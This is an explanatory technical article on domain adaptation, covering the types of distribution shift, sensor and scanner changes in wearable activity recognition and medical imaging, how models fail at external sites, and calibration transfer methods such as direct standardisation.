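# Domain adaptation for models that meet new sensors or new people

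## What changes when a trained model meets a new sensor or new people

Domain adaptation is the part of machine learning that deals with models used in conditions that differ from their training conditions. When a hospital replaces a scanner, or a watch maker starts selling to older customers, an unchanged model that used to perform well makes more mistakes. Adaptation methods correct the model, or the data going into it, mostly with few or no labelled examples from the new setting. The source domain is the devices, people and conditions behind the training data, and the target domain is those the model is used with. A source-only model is used on the target without any correction, and it is the baseline that an adapted model has to beat. Sometimes the adapted model does worse on the target than the source-only model, which researchers call negative transfer.

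A watch that recognises activities might contain an accelerometer, which measures acceleration (gravity included) along three axes fixed to the case, and a gyroscope, which measures the rate of rotation about those axes. Software cuts the readings into short windows. *Characterizing the Performance Gap in Human Activity Recognition for Older Adults* (Khayami, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten-second windows of accelerometer data at 30 readings a second, so each window holds 300 readings per axis. The input x is one window, and the answer y is an activity such as sitting, standing or walking.

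### What a test score measures

A model learns from many pairs (x, y). Statistically these are draws from a source distribution $P_S(x,y)$, which assigns a probability to each combination of signal and activity for this watch, worn this way, by these people. Training looks for a model f that makes few errors on the draws, and a test on held-out pairs estimates

$$R_S(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_S}\,[\ell(f(x),y)],$$

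where $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The owner of a different watch cares about $R_T(f)$, the same average taken over the target distribution $P_T(x,y)$. A small $R_S$ puts no limit on $R_T$ unless the two distributions have something in common. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) includes the extreme case: keep the inputs of a two-answer task and swap the answers, and the two tasks are directly at odds.

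The choice of held-out data matters too. A score on held-out windows from the training wearers estimates the error for those wearers. Leaving out one whole person at a time, as Khayami's group does, is a better test because it estimates the error on a new person who follows the same recording protocol with the same watch, but it gives no evidence about a new watch. Measuring the error is even harder after release. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) points out that real-world inputs arrive without true answers, so the score can't simply be recomputed. The same is true for a watch.

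### Covariate, label and concept shift

Any correction therefore rests on an assumption about what stayed the same. The usual way to state one is to factor the joint distribution, which works in two directions:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

$P(x)$ is how often each signal occurs, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of each activity given the signal. $P(y)$ is the share of the wearers' day spent on each activity, and $P(x \mid y)$ is how often each signal occurs during a given activity. Each type of shift is named according to which of these factors changes.

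| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | On the wrist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$ | $P(y \mid x)$ | People walk more slowly than anyone in the training data, but the slow signal still means walking |
| Label shift | $P(y)$ | $P(x \mid y)$ | People sit for more of the day, and sitting looks as it did |
| Concept shift | $P(y \mid x)$ | $P(x)$, in the strict definition | A signal that used to mean slow walking now comes from cleaning a room |
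| Conditional shift | $P(x \mid y)$ | $P(y)$ | "Walking" now includes dog walking and shopping |

*Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024), a survey of more than 400 papers, gives these definitions, and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) sorts medical imaging methods by the same four definitions. In practice, P(x) often changes along with the concept, and most people still call this concept shift.

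Bayes' rule links the two factorisations, so a change in a factor of one usually changes the other too. Suppose an ambiguous pattern occurs in 20% of walking windows and 10% of standing windows. If the training wearers walk and stand equally often, the pattern means walking with probability 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5), or two thirds. For people who stand four times as much as they walk, the probability is 0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or one third. The best prediction changes from walking to standing, even though the sensor patterns for each activity are the same as before. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) accordingly lists $P(y \mid x)$ as changed under label shift and $P(x \mid y)$ as changed under covariate shift. It makes sense to reserve "concept shift" for changes in $P(y \mid x)$ that the new class shares do not explain. The same paper ranks concept shift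 as the hardest type for any learning system, because no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between input and answer.

Under covariate shift, by contrast, the right answer for every input stays the same, so a model that had learned $P(y \mid x)$ perfectly would carry over. But a real model fits well only where it had data, and Castro and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees its performance on kinds of input missing from training.

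### Where the shifts come from

The formulas leave out the cause. For that it helps to add a hidden variable, as Castro and colleagues do for anatomy behind a medical image. Let z be the true movement of the wrist. The activity produces the movement, and the watch turns the movement into readings:

$$P(x,y) = P(y)\sum_z P(z \mid y)\,P(x \mid z).$$

An acquisition shift is a change in the measurement (sensor, settings, placement or processing software). It alters $P(x \mid z)$, so the same movement produces different readings. A population shift is a change in the people or things being measured. It alters $P(y)$, the mix of activities, or $P(z \mid y)$, the way people move during each activity. Castro's group uses "population shift" more narrowly and calls these two changes prevalence shift and manifestation shift, respectively.

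The formula assumes that the activity causes the signal. Castro's test is to ask whether editing the input would have changed the label. Editing a watch recording does not change what the wearer was doing, so the assumption holds here. It would fail if annotators had labelled the windows by looking at the signal.

Since the movement itself, z, is hidden, a new sensor and a new way of moving both appear in the data as a changed $P(x \mid y)$, but the remedy depends on the cause. When only the sensor changes (an acquisition shift), the movement is intact, and it may be possible to convert the readings back. When people move differently, $P(z \mid y)$ changes, and Castro and colleagues see no way to correct for this without strong assumptions about the form of the change.

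### A replacement watch

Two activity monitors can give different readings for the same movement. In *Comparison of Raw Acceleration from the GENEA and ActiGraph™ GT3X+ Activity Monitors* (2013), John, Sasaki and colleagues put two research monitors on a laboratory shaker, and the GENEA read 3.5 to 6.2% higher than the GT3X+ at every frequency they tried. Possible causes they suggest include differences in the filters that manufacturers apply before digitising the signal, the reading at zero acceleration, and the sensitivity of the chip.

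Sensor specifications list other differences, such as sampling rate and resolution. According to *Comparison of EMG, Video, and Actigraphy Signals for Detecting Motor Activity*, the GENEActive monitor takes 85.7 readings a second at 12-bit resolution, and the Axivity AX6 takes 50 at 16 bits. Across the activity datasets in *HALO* (2026), rates run from 20 to 100 readings a second, so a four-second window can hold from 80 to 400 readings per channel. A network that tracks time by position in the sequence therefore receives the same motion as a different pattern when the sampling rate changes.

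All of this is acquisition shift. Whether it is also a covariate or a concept shift depends on whether the new device's readings for one activity resemble the old device's readings for another. If the new watch produces windows that the old one never produced for any activity, only the change in P(x) matters. Readings apparently did overlap in John's study, in which volunteers wore both monitors on one wrist while they walked, ran and did chores. A classifier trained on GENEA data mistook cleaning a room, as recorded by the GT3X+, for slow walking. John and colleagues think this was probably because the two activities gave similar acceleration values on the two devices. The sample was small, with 24 windows for most activities. When the classifier used features of the signal's rhythm instead of its size, moving it between monitors did not significantly reduce its accuracy. So the type of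 shift depends partly on which features the developer includes in x.

A software update alone can change what a device records. *The effect of software and hardware version on Apple Watch activity measurement* (Sturrock, Moineddin and colleagues, 2025) compared each person's week before an upgrade with the week after. Recorded exercise minutes rose by 13% when people moved from version 7 to version 8 of the watch's operating system, and fell by 9% from version 8 to 9. A control comparison of two weeks before the first of these upgrades showed no change. A model that takes "exercise minutes" as an input would face a concept shift, since 45 recorded minutes would no longer represent the same amount of exercise. New hardware had no detectable effect, but the analysis pooled 97 switches between many different watch models, and its interval runs from an 8% fall to an 8% rise.

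Algorithm updates can also change the values a wearable reports for past dates. Beiwe's *exporting the same data from a wearable twice* compares two exports of heart rate variability from one man's Apple Watch, made seven months apart and covering the same dates. The daily values correlated at only 0.67, and the variance in the second export was less than half that in the first. The post attributes the discrepancy to changes in the manufacturer's algorithms, though the comparison covers only one person.

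### The same watch on the other wrist

Moving the watch to the other wrist changes the signal even though the device and the person stay the same. Tang (2026) works out how in *REFIT*. The other wrist is roughly a mirror image, and reflection reverses acceleration only along the axis perpendicular to the mirror plane, so one accelerometer axis changes sign. Reflection also reverses rotation about the two axes that lie in the mirror plane, so the gyroscope's other two axes change sign. If the mirror plane is perpendicular to the y axis, the signs for the six channels (three accelerometer, then three gyroscope) are +, −, +, −, +, −. Which axes flip depends on how the manufacturer laid them out in the case.

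Refitting a sensor on the same limb can also rotate its axes. A box-shaped unit can go back into its strap in 24 orientations, with any of six faces against the body in any of four turns.

A flipped sensor axis is an acquisition shift that produces a concept shift. When the arm is held so that gravity lies along the flipped axis, the reading changes from +1 g to −1 g, which in the training data belonged to the opposite posture. P(y) is unchanged because the wearer's daily activities are the same. The shift is also "silent", in Tang's word, because the model still produces a prediction for every window.

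Besides the mirroring, $P(z \mid y)$ changes somewhat because the dominant hand does different things from the other one. Larger moves, such as from wrist to thigh, change it a great deal. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) isolates placement by holding people, device and protocol fixed. It finds that walking and similar activities look substantially different from one body position to another, while static activities stay comparatively stable. Removing gravity in preprocessing probably contributes to this stability, since sitting and standing would otherwise be exposed to the sign flips described above.

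### Older wearers

The data can also shift when the watch stays the same but the people change. Khayami and colleagues used smartwatches to record 13 adults aged 61 to 90 over seven days of ordinary life. Sitting and standing made up 87% of the windows, and lying and running less than 2% each. This is a large label shift from a training set in which volunteers perform each activity on request.

The activities also differ. Among the older adults, "walking" included leisure walks (27%), dog walking (15%), shopping (7.5%) and many other activities, whereas 97% of the younger participants' walking was leisure walking. This is a conditional shift because the same label now covers a different set of movements. The older adults also varied more in the intensity and cadence of their walking. Average differences between the age groups were no larger than those between datasets, so there is no single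 "older person's gait" for a model to learn. An unusually slow walk is a covariate shift if it is still clearly recognizable as walking, but a concept shift if it resembles the movements of a younger person pottering about the kitchen.

How much of this comes from age is unclear. Khayami and colleagues acknowledge a confound: the younger comparison group followed a script and the older one did not, and the labelling also differed. *Age Differences in Estimating Physical Activity by Wrist Accelerometry Using Machine Learning* reports only slight differences in model performance across age groups. Much of the apparent population shift may come from the difference between laboratory exercises and daily life.

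### One person as a domain

The target domain can be a single wearer. For this case, it is convenient to write the source as a mixture, $P_S(x,y) = \sum_i \alpha_i P_i(x,y)$, with one component per person. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* uses this form for sub-population shift, in which the components stay fixed and only their weights change. If a training volunteer buys the watch, all the weight moves to that person's component. A new wearer's data follows a distribution that is not among the training components.

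A short recording from one new person is a small and unbalanced domain. A morning at a desk yields hundreds of windows of sensor data, and nearly all of them show sitting, so the proportions of activities in the recording may differ greatly from those in the person's week.

A trained model often meets new people and new devices at the same time, so *SenseAgent* (2026) defines domains by user and sensing condition jointly. On one public dataset, its source domain is six users with Samsung devices, and separate tests cover new users, LG devices, and both together. Studies that do not separate the two changes risk mistaking the effect of one for the other. In the sleep study that compared muscle recordings, video and wrist monitors, every patient wore the AX6 and every control wore the GENEActive. Resampling both to 25 readings a second removes one difference between the devices, but the remaining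 differences cannot be separated from those between patients and controls.

### What data there are to work with

The most direct evidence of what a new device changes is a set of paired recordings, in which the old and new sensors capture the same movement at the same time. Abid, Poitras and colleagues (2025), in *Upper Limb Capacity, Performance, and Leisure Participation*, needed paired recordings when a manufacturer discontinued their wrist sensor partway through a study of children with cerebral palsy. Seven people wore the old model and its replacement on the same wrist for two days. Because both sensors record the same movement z, the pairs isolate the change in $P(x \mid z)$ without activity labels. They don't help with new wearers, since two people never make the same movement.

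Labelled target data, meaning new windows with their true activities, can reveal every kind of shift, including concept shift, but someone has to label it. For an individual, this is usually done in a calibration session, a short recording in which the new user performs known activities so that developers can fit the model to that person.

Unlabelled target data are much easier to collect than labelled target data, but they provide information only about $P_T(x)$. Unsupervised domain adaptation trains on them together with labelled source data. How much they help depends on what is assumed to have changed. If only the class shares have changed, then $P_T(x) = \sum_y P_T(y)\,P_S(x \mid y)$, and the new shares can be estimated from unlabelled windows alone, as long as the activities produce distinguishable signals. A concept shift that doesn't change $P(x)$ can't be detected from unlabelled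 data.

In the most restricted case, test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model using only the unlabelled inputs it meets in use, without the source data. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) lists bandwidth, privacy, commercial interest and too little computing power to reprocess the source data as reasons they may be missing. A watch already on someone's arm usually lacks the source data. According to Xiao and Snoek, the large majority of test-time methods assume covariate shift. Wearing the watch on the wrong wrist violates that assumption, and so does a sedentary week.

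### The parts of the network that a correction can change

A neural network passes an input window x through a series of layers to compute a representation, the vector of features that goes into the final layer. The final layer combines those features into one number per activity, and the softmax function converts the numbers into output scores that are positive and add up to one, so people often read them as probabilities. To decide whether to act, for example by logging a walk, the watch compares a score with a threshold called the operating point.

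Many networks also rescale their internal signals between layers. For a signal u,

$$\bar{u} = \frac{u-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad u' = \gamma\,\bar{u} + \beta .$$

The normalisation statistics are the mean μ and the standard deviation σ (the square root of the variance), and in a source-only model they come from the source data. The model learns γ and β during training. Suppose a replacement watch reads 5% high on every channel. The signals after the first layer then have a shifted mean and a standard deviation 5% larger, so normalising them with the old μ and σ gives the wrong values. Re-estimating both on the new watch's data cancels the error exactly if the wearers and their activities have not changed. Re-estimating does not correct a reversed axis. If a signal comes from that axis alone, $\bar{u}$ still has the wrong sign.

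The methods Tang reviews act at different stages of prediction. AdaBN replaces the normalization mean μ and standard deviation σ. Tent, by Wang and colleagues, does the same and also tunes the scale γ and shift β, which make up less than 1% of a model's parameters. SHOT changes the layers that compute the representation, T3A replaces the final layer with typical examples of each class, and LAME leaves the network unchanged and revises the output scores. REFIT works on the input, rotating the sensor axes back before the window reaches the model.

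## How models fail after the change

Most of the careful measurements of how models fail after a change of device or people come from medicine, where studies commonly report recall, specificity and the area under the curve (AUC). Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of diseased cases that a model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag. Both depend on the operating point, which is the score threshold for flagging a case, but the AUC does not. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. If a new scanner lowers every score by the same amount, the AUC stays the same but recall can fall sharply.

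### Channels that change meaning, scale or resolution

A trained filter applies the same weights to each input channel even when the channel's contents have changed. A new device can differ in scale, as when a watch reads 5% high, or in resolution. If each pixel now covers twice the width of tissue, a cell that used to span twenty pixels spans ten, and a filter tuned to the larger outline responds weakly or to the wrong structure. When a phone is moved from the thigh to the upper arm, its readings may keep the same units and range but describe a different movement.

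*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, by Napoli and Borin, includes a measurement of how far such changes push the data apart. The two authors took eight sets of phone recordings and trained a simple linear classifier, for each pair of sets, to guess which set a window came from. If the classifier guesses correctly on a share a of held-out windows, the separability is

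$$\max(0,\; 2a - 1),$$

which is 0 for coin-flipping and 1 for perfect guessing. The paper's text calls the averages "accuracy", but the formula and the table caption put them on this rescaled measure, so 0.912 corresponds to about 96% correct guesses.

| What differs between the two sets | Pairs | Mean separability | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body position only | 6 | 0.912 | 95.6% |
| People, phones and protocol, same position | 4 | 0.781 | 89.1% |
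| Both | 18 | 0.876 | 93.8% |

Changing everything separates the data less than changing position alone, probably because the rows compare different positions. Five of the six position-only pairs include the shin or the upper arm, compared with eight of the eighteen pairs in the last row. All six position-only pairs also come from a single data collection. The figures therefore support the claim that moving the sensor far on the body can matter more than new people with new phones, but not that every move does. Napoli and Borin had already resampled all recordings to one rate, removed gravity and put the units on a common scale, so crude differences in scale cannot explain the result.

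Models trained without any special method classified about 68% of windows correctly on a new dataset and about 48% on a new body position. The training data for the second test was also less varied (three training sets instead of five), so position may not account for the whole gap.

High separability does not always mean high error. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, trained a standard detector of dividing cells on images of breast tumours from four scanners. The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of detections that are correct, averaged 0.683 when training and test images came from the same scanner and 0.325 when the training images came from a single other scanner. A separability measure of the same family did not reflect the drop. This is plausible because a domain classifier can use any difference, including a colour tint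 that the detector ignores, while a small change in the one feature the detector needs may cause the whole drop.

How well a model transfers between two devices can also depend on the direction of transfer. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to image a cross-section of the retina. In *A Hierarchical Deep Learning Architecture for Diagnosing Retinal Diseases*, Lopukhova, Idrisova and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between two makes of OCT scanner using 2,185 images from one clinic in Ufa, Russia. A model transferred from the Avanti XR to the REVO NX reached 86.1% accuracy and an AUC of 0.896. In the opposite direction, it reached 74.7% and 0.769. A simpler network scored about seven points lower in both directions, so the gap between directions was again about eleven points. The cause therefore probably lies in the images rather than the network's design.

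Lopukhova and colleagues attribute the losses to differences in optics, noise reduction and resolution, but these would not by themselves make one direction worse. A model trained on detailed images may depend on detail that the other scanner doesn't record, whereas a model trained on coarser images can find its coarse features on both. Alternatively, one scanner's images may be harder for any model. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), a study of tumour segmentation on microscope slides, every model did worst on the same scanner even though every training set included it. Training and testing on each scanner separately would distinguish these explanations. If a model trained on Avanti images also scores only 75% on other Avanti images, transfer explains little of the low score.

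The effect of a new scanner also depends on the type of imaging. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) reports that changing scanners reduced performance in eleven of fourteen cases, with the largest losses for MRI, moderate ones for X-ray and minimal ones for CT. The paper hypothesizes that image features depend on the scanner's settings more in some types of imaging than in others. This is consistent with the fact that CT scanners report density on a standard scale where water is zero, while the brightness of an ordinary MRI image has no fixed unit.

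### Marks of the source site or device

Some features in the training data predict the answer only because of how the data were assembled. Suppose that half the training images show disease, and that 90% of the diseased images but only 10% of the healthy ones come from clinic B, whose camera leaves a faint tint. In these data the tint multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and its absence divides them by 9. The best possible predictions for the source domain use the tint, so a model that uses it scores better on a held-out test drawn from the same mixture. At a hospital whose camera leaves no tint, an eye whose lesions alone would justify odds of 4 to 1 for disease gets odds of 4 to 9, a probability of 31%, and the model calls it healthy.

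Something like this may have happened in a retinal study, *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* (Abinash and Krishnamoorthy, October 2026). Abinash and Krishnamoorthy trained a network on 4,217 photographs of the back of the eye, split about equally between cataract, glaucoma, diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina's blood vessels) and normal eyes. On held-out images from the same collection, it found all 165 cases of retinopathy with no false alarms. On an external cohort of 3,907 images that they then assembled, it found none of the 457 cases of retinopathy and gave none of them a retinopathy probability above 0.17.

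They attribute this to two differences. The training images mostly showed advanced disease with obvious lesions, while the external set included moderate cases, and the external photographs had a different colour cast. Correcting the colours and averaging predictions over six altered views of each image raised recall to 39.61%. They chose the correction after seeing the failure, so they treat the improvement as exploratory, but it suggests that the colour difference caused part of the failure.

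The perfect internal score is a warning sign. The training collection merges several public datasets without recording which image came from which, so Abinash and Krishnamoorthy could not confine each source to one half of the split. The network may have learned to recognise where the retinopathy images came from as well as the disease. Source and disease are also confounded in the external cohort, where all the retinopathy images come from one dataset and all the others from a second. After the correction, the AUC for retinopathy was 0.988 despite the poor recall. Part of that AUC could come from telling the two datasets apart, so it is weaker evidence than usual that the model still ranked the images well and went wrong only in the final decision.

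Larger training collections, which can still come from few institutions, have not removed the problem. Pathology foundation models are large networks trained on huge numbers of tissue images and reused for many tasks. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) introduces PathoROB, a benchmark of how strongly such models respond to laboratory procedures and scanner hardware, covering 20 models and 34 medical centres. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), the sensitivity to these non-biological effects persisted.

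A model's representations can also contain information about the patient. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) froze networks that they had trained to find disease in chest X-rays and trained a small classifier on the networks' representations. The classifier could predict the patient's age, sex and race. As the group notes, this doesn't prove that the networks use that information. But across many trained models, those whose representations revealed more about age also had larger differences in error between age groups, with a correlation of 0.82 for the task of recognising a clear X-ray.

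### An average that holds while one group loses

The error on the target is a weighted average over groups of people,

$$R_T(f) = \sum_g \pi_g\, R_g(f),$$

where $\pi_g$ is the share of group g and $R_g$ is the error within it. Suppose that a group makes up 5% of patients and its error rises from 10% to 40%. This adds only 1.5 points to the average. If the other 95% gain two points from a sharper scanner, the average improves. In the retinal cohort, accuracy after colour correction was 87.4% even though the network missed three in five cases of retinopathy, because 2,873 of the 3,907 images showed normal eyes.

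Yang and colleagues tested whether models that treat patient groups equally at one hospital still do so at another. They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston, varying the task, the training method and the settings, and compared each model's error rates across patient groups. On the Boston data, the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 reached 30 points on some tasks. Several training methods could close such gaps on that data with little loss in AUC.

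Models with the best overall AUC at the source site still tended to have the best AUC on X-rays from other sites. Performance gaps between groups carried over less reliably. In five of sixteen combinations of disease and group, models with smaller gaps at the source tended to have larger ones elsewhere, and in three more the relation was weak. A hospital that picks a vendor's model because it performs evenly across groups at the vendor's site may therefore find that it performs unevenly at its own. Models whose representations revealed less about age, sex and race often had smaller gaps at new sites, which fits the idea that the link between group and disease had changed between hospitals.

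Sensitivity can also differ between groups because the disease is more common in some than in others. *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* describes a model that detects obstructed airflow from chest X-rays. Its sensitivity was 32 percentage points lower for Asian than for White patients, and 46 points lower at ages 18 to 44 than at 65 to 74. Specificity was higher in the groups with low sensitivity, and obstruction was rarer there. As with any label shift, the same ambiguous X-ray should get a lower probability where the disease is rarer, so fewer true cases pass a shared threshold. Even a well-calibrated model would show some of this gap, though the consequences for patients are the same whatever the cause. If a clinic's new branch serves mostly young adults, overall sensitivity will be lower there even if the model performs the same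 within each age group.

Sometimes the signal itself differs between groups. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review, cites a result by Benčević and colleagues on software that outlines skin lesions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap with the correct outline was 0.904 on light skin and 0.744 on dark skin. Lower contrast between lesion and skin is a plausible reason. If so, changing the threshold would not recover the missing edge.

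A model can perform evenly across racial groups, as *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* shows for one that detects a weakly pumping heart from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Three of the sites used GE machines and one used Philips, and the participants included 716 American Indians, a group that research often leaves out.

### Wrong answers with high scores

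For a representation h and only two classes, the final layer and the softmax function reduce to

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = w \cdot h + b,$$

with w and b fixed in training. Nothing in the formula measures whether h resembles anything from the source domain. Take b = 0 and an image with s = 2, so that p is 0.88. If a new scanner makes every feature 1.5 times larger, s becomes 3 and p rises to 0.95. The model is now more certain of its answer, and the image contains no more evidence than before.

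The effect of a new sensor is clearest when the patients stay the same. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models on 384 slides, each scanned on five devices. The AUC remained largely stable across scanners, but the calibration of the probabilities shifted, and neither a bigger model nor more pre-training reliably prevented it. A user who acts on any score above 0.8 could therefore treat the same tissue differently depending on the scanner, and checking only the AUC would not reveal the problem.

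Standard ways of estimating uncertainty offer limited protection. According to *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), Kompa and colleagues argued that medical image classifiers stay overconfident even after score calibration, and Ovadia and colleagues found that popular uncertainty methods, including averaging over several networks, become much less well calibrated under distribution shift.

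Whether anyone notices the failure depends on the type of error the model makes. In *ViT-radiomics fusion for lymph node classification in ultrasound images*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to tell malignant from benign lymph nodes. At a second centre, recall fell from 87% to 31% while specificity stayed at 91%. Most of the "benign" results there would have been correct, and doctors would have discovered the missed cancers later, if at all.

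Paun, Taciuc and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization of a CNN*, found the opposite failure when they took a model trained on images of mouth and throat cancer and tested it on lymph node tissue. The model correctly identified 91% of the cancerous images but only 33% of the non-cancerous ones. It called 15,308 of 20,000 images cancerous when 8,225 were, an excess a laboratory would spot within a day.

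Doctors may also trust a model in a new place because it did well in the old one. In the pooled comparisons of *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, models beat human practitioners 82.9% to 77.3% in the city or country where the models were developed. In other cities and countries, the models scored 74.1% and the practitioners 76.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

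Calibration does sometimes hold. *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* describes a model that estimates heart function from chest CT. Its Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, where lower is better) remained stable at an outside hospital, at 0.117. About 17% of the patients there had the condition, so giving everyone a probability of 17% would have scored 0.144. The model's probabilities weren't very informative to begin with.

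### Why an external test mixes the causes

Most evaluations compare test results at the source with results at one other site. The device and the people nearly always change together, as in the sleep study, where patients and controls wore different monitors. Each hospital buys its own scanners, follows its own protocols and treats people who live nearby or are referred to it. People also choose different consumer devices depending on price and their age. Han's two centres are typical in differing in both equipment and patients, though their records are unusually complete.

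| | Training centre | External centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound scanners | Two Philips models | Philips, GE and Mindray models |
| Mean age of patients | 57 | 52 |
| Men | 59% | 46% |
| Images taken after cancer treatment | 59% | 12% |
| Malignant images | 38% | 49% |
| Images of nodes in the neck | 98% | 76% |
| How doctors confirmed the diagnosis | Fine-needle biopsy | Fine-needle, core-needle or surgical biopsy |

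The AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73. The larger share of malignant images can't explain the drop on its own, because the AUC compares one malignant image with one benign image whatever their proportions. Any of the other differences in the table might explain it. The AUC fell even though Han's group had cropped out the on-screen scan settings and depth scales, the most obvious marks of the device.

Write $R_{d,p}$ for a model's error with device d and people p, either of which can be old or new. An external test measures the left-hand side of

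$$R_{\text{new,new}} - R_{\text{old,old}} = \left(R_{\text{new,old}} - R_{\text{old,old}}\right) + \left(R_{\text{new,new}} - R_{\text{new,old}}\right).$$

The first bracket is the harm from using the new device on the old patients, and the second is the added harm from then changing the patients. The test does not measure $R_{\text{new,old}}$, so the result is consistent with any split between the two brackets. The split also depends on which change comes first. If the new scanner blurs only small lesions and only the new patients have small lesions, neither change does harm alone, and the formula assigns all the harm to whichever change comes second.

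The same drop can also reflect a change in how the disease is defined between sites, or an internal score that was too high. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani, 2026) describes a liver fibrosis model whose AUC fell from 0.816 to 0.746 and 0.793 in two outside cohorts that used different reference definitions, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Han's group split its data by image, not by patient, so images of one person's lymph nodes could appear in both the training and test sets. Some of the fall to 0.73 may come from losing that advantage.

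Measuring one of the missing combinations requires a study designed for that purpose. *SCORPION* (2025) contains 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five scanners, for a total of 2,400 aligned images. Like the paired recordings from two wrist sensors, these images isolate the effect of the device, so researchers can use them to estimate the first bracket.

Pairs cannot isolate the effect of new people, so researchers match groups instead. *Advancing fair and explainable machine learning for neuroimaging dementia pattern classification* compares non-Hispanic White, non-Hispanic Black and Hispanic participants, with 142 healthy people and 142 with dementia from each group, matched by age and sex. Matching removes differences in the mix of cases and reduces the influence of the site, but the groups may still have been scanned on different scanners. It also excluded many participants, because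 every subgroup had to be as small as the smallest one, Hispanic people with dementia.

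## Converting the new sensor's signal to match the old one

The simplest way to adapt a model to a new sensor is to correct its input. Developers estimate a transform T that turns a reading from the new device into the reading the old device would have given, and the unchanged model f then predicts f(T(x)). If T is accurate, every model built for the old device works with the new one, including commercial models whose weights the user cannot change. In terms of the hidden movement z, T should reverse the change in $P(x \mid z)$ without changing $P(z \mid y)$, the way people move. A transform estimated from the wrong data changes both.

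### Samples measured on both devices

Chemists call this calibration transfer. A near-infrared spectrometer measures how much light a sample absorbs at several hundred wavelengths, and a regression model uses the spectrum to predict a property such as moisture content. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) explains that the chemistry determines the spectrum and that absorbance at each wavelength is roughly linear in concentration. A second spectrometer responds a little differently to the same sample, so the regression model gives wrong answers on the second instrument's spectra.

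A physical sample, unlike a wrist movement, can be measured on both instruments. One standard dataset contains measurements of the same corn samples on different spectrometers. *Transfer Learning for Moderate-Dimensional Ridge-Regularized Robust Linear Regression* (2026) uses another dataset, which covers 615 pharmaceutical tablets, each measured on two spectrometers at 650 wavelengths.

Put the readings of n shared samples into two matrices, $X_{\text{old}}$ and $X_{\text{new}}$, with one row per sample and one column per wavelength. Direct standardisation looks for the matrix C that converts one into the other with the smallest squared error:

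$$C = \arg\min_C \lVert X_{\text{new}}\,C - X_{\text{old}}\rVert^2 = X_{\text{new}}^{+}\,X_{\text{old}} .$$

The symbol + stands for the pseudoinverse, which extends the matrix inverse to matrices that are not square. A later reading x from the new instrument becomes xC, which is the input to the old regression model. Both instruments must measure the same tablets, but the amount of drug in each tablet can be unknown because the formula contains no labels.

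The matrix C, which converts the new device's readings to match the old one's, has too many entries to estimate from 20 tablets. With 650 wavelengths, it has 422,500. Many different matrices reproduce the old readings of those 20 tablets perfectly, but most would do badly on the next tablet. Piecewise direct standardisation reduces the number of unknowns by letting each corrected reading depend only on nearby readings. If C is zero outside ten-by-ten blocks along its diagonal, only 6,500 entries remain. This assumes that the two devices differ locally, for instance because one records each peak a few wavelengths further along.

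### How well standardisation works on gas sensors

Cheap gas sensors of the same model differ from copy to copy, so manufacturers have to calibrate each one in the laboratory. In *Comparison of Transfer Learning and Established Calibration Transfer Methods*, Robin, Amann and colleagues (2023) tried to shorten calibration from about ten days to two hours. They exposed seven copies of one sensor to 930 random gas mixtures and trained a neural network to estimate the concentration of acetone in parts per billion (ppb). Each copy has four sensing layers, and each layer gives 1,440 readings per heating cycle, so direct standardisation has to estimate about two million numbers per layer.

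The group trained the network on up to six copies and then moved it to the seventh with the help of a few "transfer" mixtures that all the sensors had measured. Besides the two kinds of standardisation, they tried transfer learning, which continues training the network on the seventh sensor's transfer mixtures, and a global model trained on all the data at once. These are the root mean squared errors (roughly, the typical size of a mistake) with six source sensors and only five transfer mixtures:

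| Method | Error on the seventh sensor (ppb) |
|---|---|
| No correction | about 31 |
| Direct standardisation | No usable result |
| Piecewise direct standardisation | about 24 |
| Global model | 24.9 |
| Transfer learning | 17.7 |
| For comparison: the network on the six sensors it was trained on | 12.1 |

With 25 mixtures, direct standardisation recovered, doing better than the piecewise version and almost as well as transfer learning. Neither form of standardisation improved between 125 and 600 mixtures, while the errors of transfer learning and the global model fell below 12.1 ppb. This would be expected if the two sensors differ partly in ways that no linear map can convert, since extra samples make the estimate of the map more precise but leave it linear.

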